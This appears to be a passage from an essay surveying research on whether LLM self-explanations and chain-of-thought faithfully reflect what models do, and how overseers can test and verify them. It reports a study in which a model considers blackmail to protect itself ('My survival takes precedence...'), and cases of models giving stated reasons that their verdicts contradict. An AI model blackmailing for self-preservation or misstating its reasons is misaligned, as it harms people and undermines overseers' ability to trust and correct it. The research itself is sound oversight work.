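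In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in January with 28 people and GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The explanations raised prediction accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The participants' comments suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, one participant read that the American school lunch programme serves eligible students, and inferred that few students are guaranteed a lunch. Explanations were little use when the new question changed a condition they had not covered. They could also distract people with convincing details that were irrelevant to the next answer, which led some people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant, for example, read a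 comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous.

The gains were far larger when models made the predictions, about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so a study that uses only models as predictors may overstate how much people would learn.

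Mayne and colleagues did use models, and they found that explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all helped. Their 7,000 test cases were mostly pairs of real records, such as two patients who differed in one or two features. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

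If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about behaviour, but the amount varied with the subject. The average was 43% for predicting diabetes and 6% for trolley-style moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer.

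An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything particular to the model that wrote it. Most of the gain remained when Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, for instance from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models. Models that agree on a verdict may share the same criteria, so the substitute could also describe the first model's reasons accurately.

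A second study by the same Viennese researchers, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama 3 8B's chain of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18, so much of the benefit came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage. Explanations written after the answer improved predictions by only 3 to 4.5 points.

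### Changing the facts behind the reason

An auditor who can rerun the model can test its stated reason without making predictions. If the model gives some fact as its reason, the auditor can change that fact, keep the rest of the case the same and see whether the verdict changes.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system for experiments of this kind. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a short animation script and wrote that the call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. It actually returns 2 to 11, and Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs. The script named the function's two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 runs. This test would therefore support an explanation that attributed the mistake to the misleading names, but not one that attributed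 it to difficult arithmetic.

The test is harder to interpret when several reasons support a verdict. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for American public housing. They have more than $100,000 in assets and own a suitable home, either of which is enough to bar them.

| Assets | Home | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | Owns one | Denied |
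| Under the limit | Owns one | Denied |
| Over the limit | Doesn't own one | Denied |
| Under the limit | Doesn't own one | Allowed |

Gemma 4 12B explained the denial by citing the family's assets. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but a family that acted on it would reduce their assets, reapply and be denied again because of the home.

Arunkumar had 20 models explain denials under seven sets of rules for benefits and computer access. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited, without changing what the person had asked for, could reverse the decision. In six of the rule sets, when a denial had two or more reasons, fixing only one almost never reversed it. The leading models' explanations passed for 92% to 99% of these denials, while those of models with 8 to 21 billion parameters passed for 23% to 70%. Asking for every rule behind the denial helped all the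 open models that had much room to improve.

Three model judges then rated a sample of the explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were correct and whether changing exactly those facts would get the request allowed. The last two columns show how likely each judge was to rate a passing explanation above a failing one, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | Correctness rating | Outcome rating |
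|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

A judge who checks only whether the reasons are true will correctly approve the explanation about assets. Asking about the outcome makes the judge consider what else could block the request. Qwen's score shows that this isn't enough for every judge, so a developer should first test the judge on cases where the rules give a known answer.

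The test was also lenient, because an explanation passed if at least one change to the cited facts would work. For three of the smaller models, 25% to 34% of explanations passed, but making the exact changes the models told people to make worked 17% to 21% of the time.

The rules made these decisions and the models only explained them, so the study does not measure whether a model's own verdicts depend on its reasons. But an auditor testing for that dependence would face the same difficulty. If the auditor changes the stated fact and the verdict stays the same, the fact may have played no part, or a second reason may have been enough without it. The auditor can tell which by keeping the stated fact and changing everything else. The family's application fails whenever their assets are over the limit, whatever the other facts are, so the assets are a real reason even though removing them does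 not change the decision.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) propose letting people run a limited number of such tests on the models used to make decisions about them. They distinguish someone who wants a better decision next time from someone who wants to overturn the last one. Learning that $5,000 more income would have secured a loan helps an applicant who plans to reapply, but it is a poor way to discover that the lender used faulty data. An applicant who suspected that the lender's model relied on her postcode could change only the postcode and see whether the decision changed.

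### Holding a model to its reason

Courts that follow precedent treat the reason for a decision as a rule for later cases. A court that decides a similar case differently must point to a relevant difference or admit that it is departing from the rule. An auditor can hold a model to its reasons in the same way. The auditor writes the stated reason as a rule, and someone who hasn't seen the model's other verdicts works out what the rule requires in a set of new cases. The model then judges those cases, and its verdicts should match what the rule requires.

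GPT-5.2 failed a simple test of this kind in Mayne and colleagues' study. A car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, on "the principle of not taking active measures". With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. That principle doesn't depend on who is in the road, so it cannot explain both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. But each model answered each version only once, so an auditor would need repeated runs to rule out chance.

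The auditor's choice of later cases determines how strongly a good result suggests that a model is committed to its rule. Suppose a committed model always follows the rule, while an uncommitted model happens to agree with it in 80% of cases because most are easy. The uncommitted model would still match the rule ten times in a row 11% of the time, so ten matches are only about 9 times as likely from a committed model as from an uncommitted one. If the auditor picks cases in which an uncommitted model would agree only half the time, ten matches are 1,024 times as likely from a committed model.

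For the nurse, the model might say that she should report the error because a report lets the hospital find out what went wrong. A good test is to change the case so that the hospital already knows what went wrong. If the model still says she should report it, but now gives honesty as the reason, its first reason was at most part of the basis for its verdict. Changing the friend's name or the drug would be a much weaker test, since nearly any reason for reporting would still apply.

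Exceptions make failures harder to judge. Most moral reasons hold only when other things are equal, so a model that departs from its rule may be responding to a relevant difference between cases. But if it can add an exception whenever a case doesn't fit the rule, it can justify either verdict, as a lawyer can with Llewellyn's canons. The auditor can ask the model to list its exceptions before showing it the cases, much as participants in *Constructed Criteria* committed to their hiring criteria in advance.

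If the later cases come in the same conversation, the model can read its earlier reason and follow it simply to be consistent. That may suit an overseer who wants to hold the model to a rule, but only fresh conversations can show whether the reason described how the model already tended to decide.

Stating a reason can change what a model does. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares models' moral judgments with their actions in situations that tempt them to break a norm. When Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 thought about what was at stake before acting, their actions moved closer to their own judgments, and by more than after an equally long task with no moral content. For OLMo 3, naming the norm accounted for roughly a third of the effect, with a wide range of 18% to 64%. An audit that asks for reasons first may therefore overstate how closely a model follows its own judgments when it acts without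 giving reasons.

### Editing the reasoning

Unlike the previous tests, intervention tests edit the model's reasoning, as in the experiments with dots and planted mistakes, to check whether the verdict changes too. Whether or not it changes, the result has more than one explanation.

As with Jia and Mu's planted mistakes, an unchanged answer after an edit to the reasoning doesn't show that the model ignored the text. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering a single step rarely has a meaningful effect, because models can recover the answer from the other steps. Models can also notice the edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata inserted false facts, wrong steps and unrelated text into the reasoning of nine open-weight models. When they added an invented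 rule about multiplying by nine to a puzzle about a two-digit number, the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. The models nearly always recovered, though the researchers had chosen only problems that all nine could solve.

An edit to a model's reasoning can also change the verdict through its style rather than its content. Von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning without altering its content, and this lowered accuracy more consistently than any of their other edits, including the false ones. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt, and only 7.6% of the sentences the models wrote afterwards questioned the preceding reasoning, compared with 15.3% normally. The models seem to have continued in the more confident style and checked themselves less. A researcher who had changed both the style and a premise could easily have attributed the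 effect to the premise.

An edit in a researcher's own words may also fail because the model ignores words it would never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied scenarios in which a model considers blackmail, apparently to protect itself. Handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail had almost no effect when inserted into the model's reasoning. The researchers then had the model rewrite its reasoning from the same point many times and kept the versions in which it expressed a similar thought itself. These versions had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

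When a sentence is deleted from a model's reasoning, the model often writes the same idea again a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues resampled until the idea stayed away. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the model's behavior. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and affected its behavior more. An overseer who believed the stated motive would have blamed self-preservation on the basis of sentences that had little influence, though the model might still have had that motive without writing it down.

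A third kind of edit cuts the reasoning short. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes stopping the model after each sentence in turn and making it answer immediately, to find where it first becomes confident of its eventual answer. The text after that point looks like padding, but researchers have to check what a cut removes on each kind of task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that similar cuts remove padding on tasks where the answer is settled early, but remove useful computation on tasks where the model is still working it out.

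Some influences on a model's reasoning can't be traced to a single sentence. Macar and colleagues took reasoning written under the influence of a planted hint, copied it sentence by sentence into a prompt without the hint, and measured how often the model then chose the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually over the whole chain as they added sentences. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the hint was present. Testing one sentence at a time could therefore miss a slant that runs through the whole argument.

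### Arguments that anyone can check

If an overseer can verify an argument, it doesn't matter whether the argument produced the model's verdict. For example, anyone can confirm that 91 isn't prime by multiplying 7 by 13, whatever led the model to say so.

Proof assistants such as Lean extend this to arguments too long or difficult for most people. The overseer supplies a precise statement and the model supplies a proof, both in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows. The weak point is the translation from ordinary language. For example, someone who wants to know that a program sorts lists correctly might ask for a proof that its output is always in order, but a program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy that statement.

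A program can check quotations in a more limited way, by searching the source for the exact words. A match shows that the model didn't invent them. The misleadingly shortened quotation about windmills would still pass, because its words are in the source. A reader has to look at the surrounding text to see what was left out.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a sample of checks is enough for an argument that nobody has time to check in full. They call the goal verifiability without transparency, because the reviewer doesn't need to know how the model reached its claim. In their main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every condition the schedule must meet, such as no overlap between two sessions with the same speaker. She then picks items at random and checks them against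 the records. If the list has *J* items and the schedule has a conflict, each correct check finds it with probability at least 1/*J*, however persuasive the model is.

Let *q* be the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest probability that the reviewer performs the check correctly. The chance that a false claim survives one check is then at most

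*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Each pass multiplies the evidence for the claim by 1/*q̄*, and the reviewer rejects the claim after a single failure. If the reviewer accepts only when the evidence reaches 20, they have at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a false claim.

With 100 items on the list and a reviewer who performs 90% of checks correctly, *q̄* is 0.991, and she needs 332 passes in a row. Checking every item twice would take only 200 checks and, if her mistakes were independent, would miss a lone conflict 1% of the time. Random checks save effort when many different checks would each reveal an error. To test whether a table of numbers *C* is the product of two others, *A* and *B*, a reviewer can pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If the product is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so five correctly performed checks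 would all miss the error with a probability of at most about 3%. Ordinary written arguments are usually more like the schedule, with one bad step among many good ones.

Questions without guaranteed checks offer much less protection. Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 freely questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA-Diamond, Haiku accepted 67% of the right initial answers and 15% of the wrong ones without revision. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. The questioning seems to have stopped working when the subject was too hard for Haiku.

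Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments from their guarantees because these judgments have no agreed truth to check against. A proof assistant could confirm that the nurse should report her friend if patients' safety outweighs loyalty and a report would make patients safer. It could also confirm the opposite conclusion from the opposite premises. Formalizing the argument would at least force the model to state those premises, since the checker would reject an argument that left out a deciding premise. Some of the premises are factual, and the hospital's records might show whether it investigates errors calmly or sacks the people who make them. The overseer would still have to decide how much the friendship should count.
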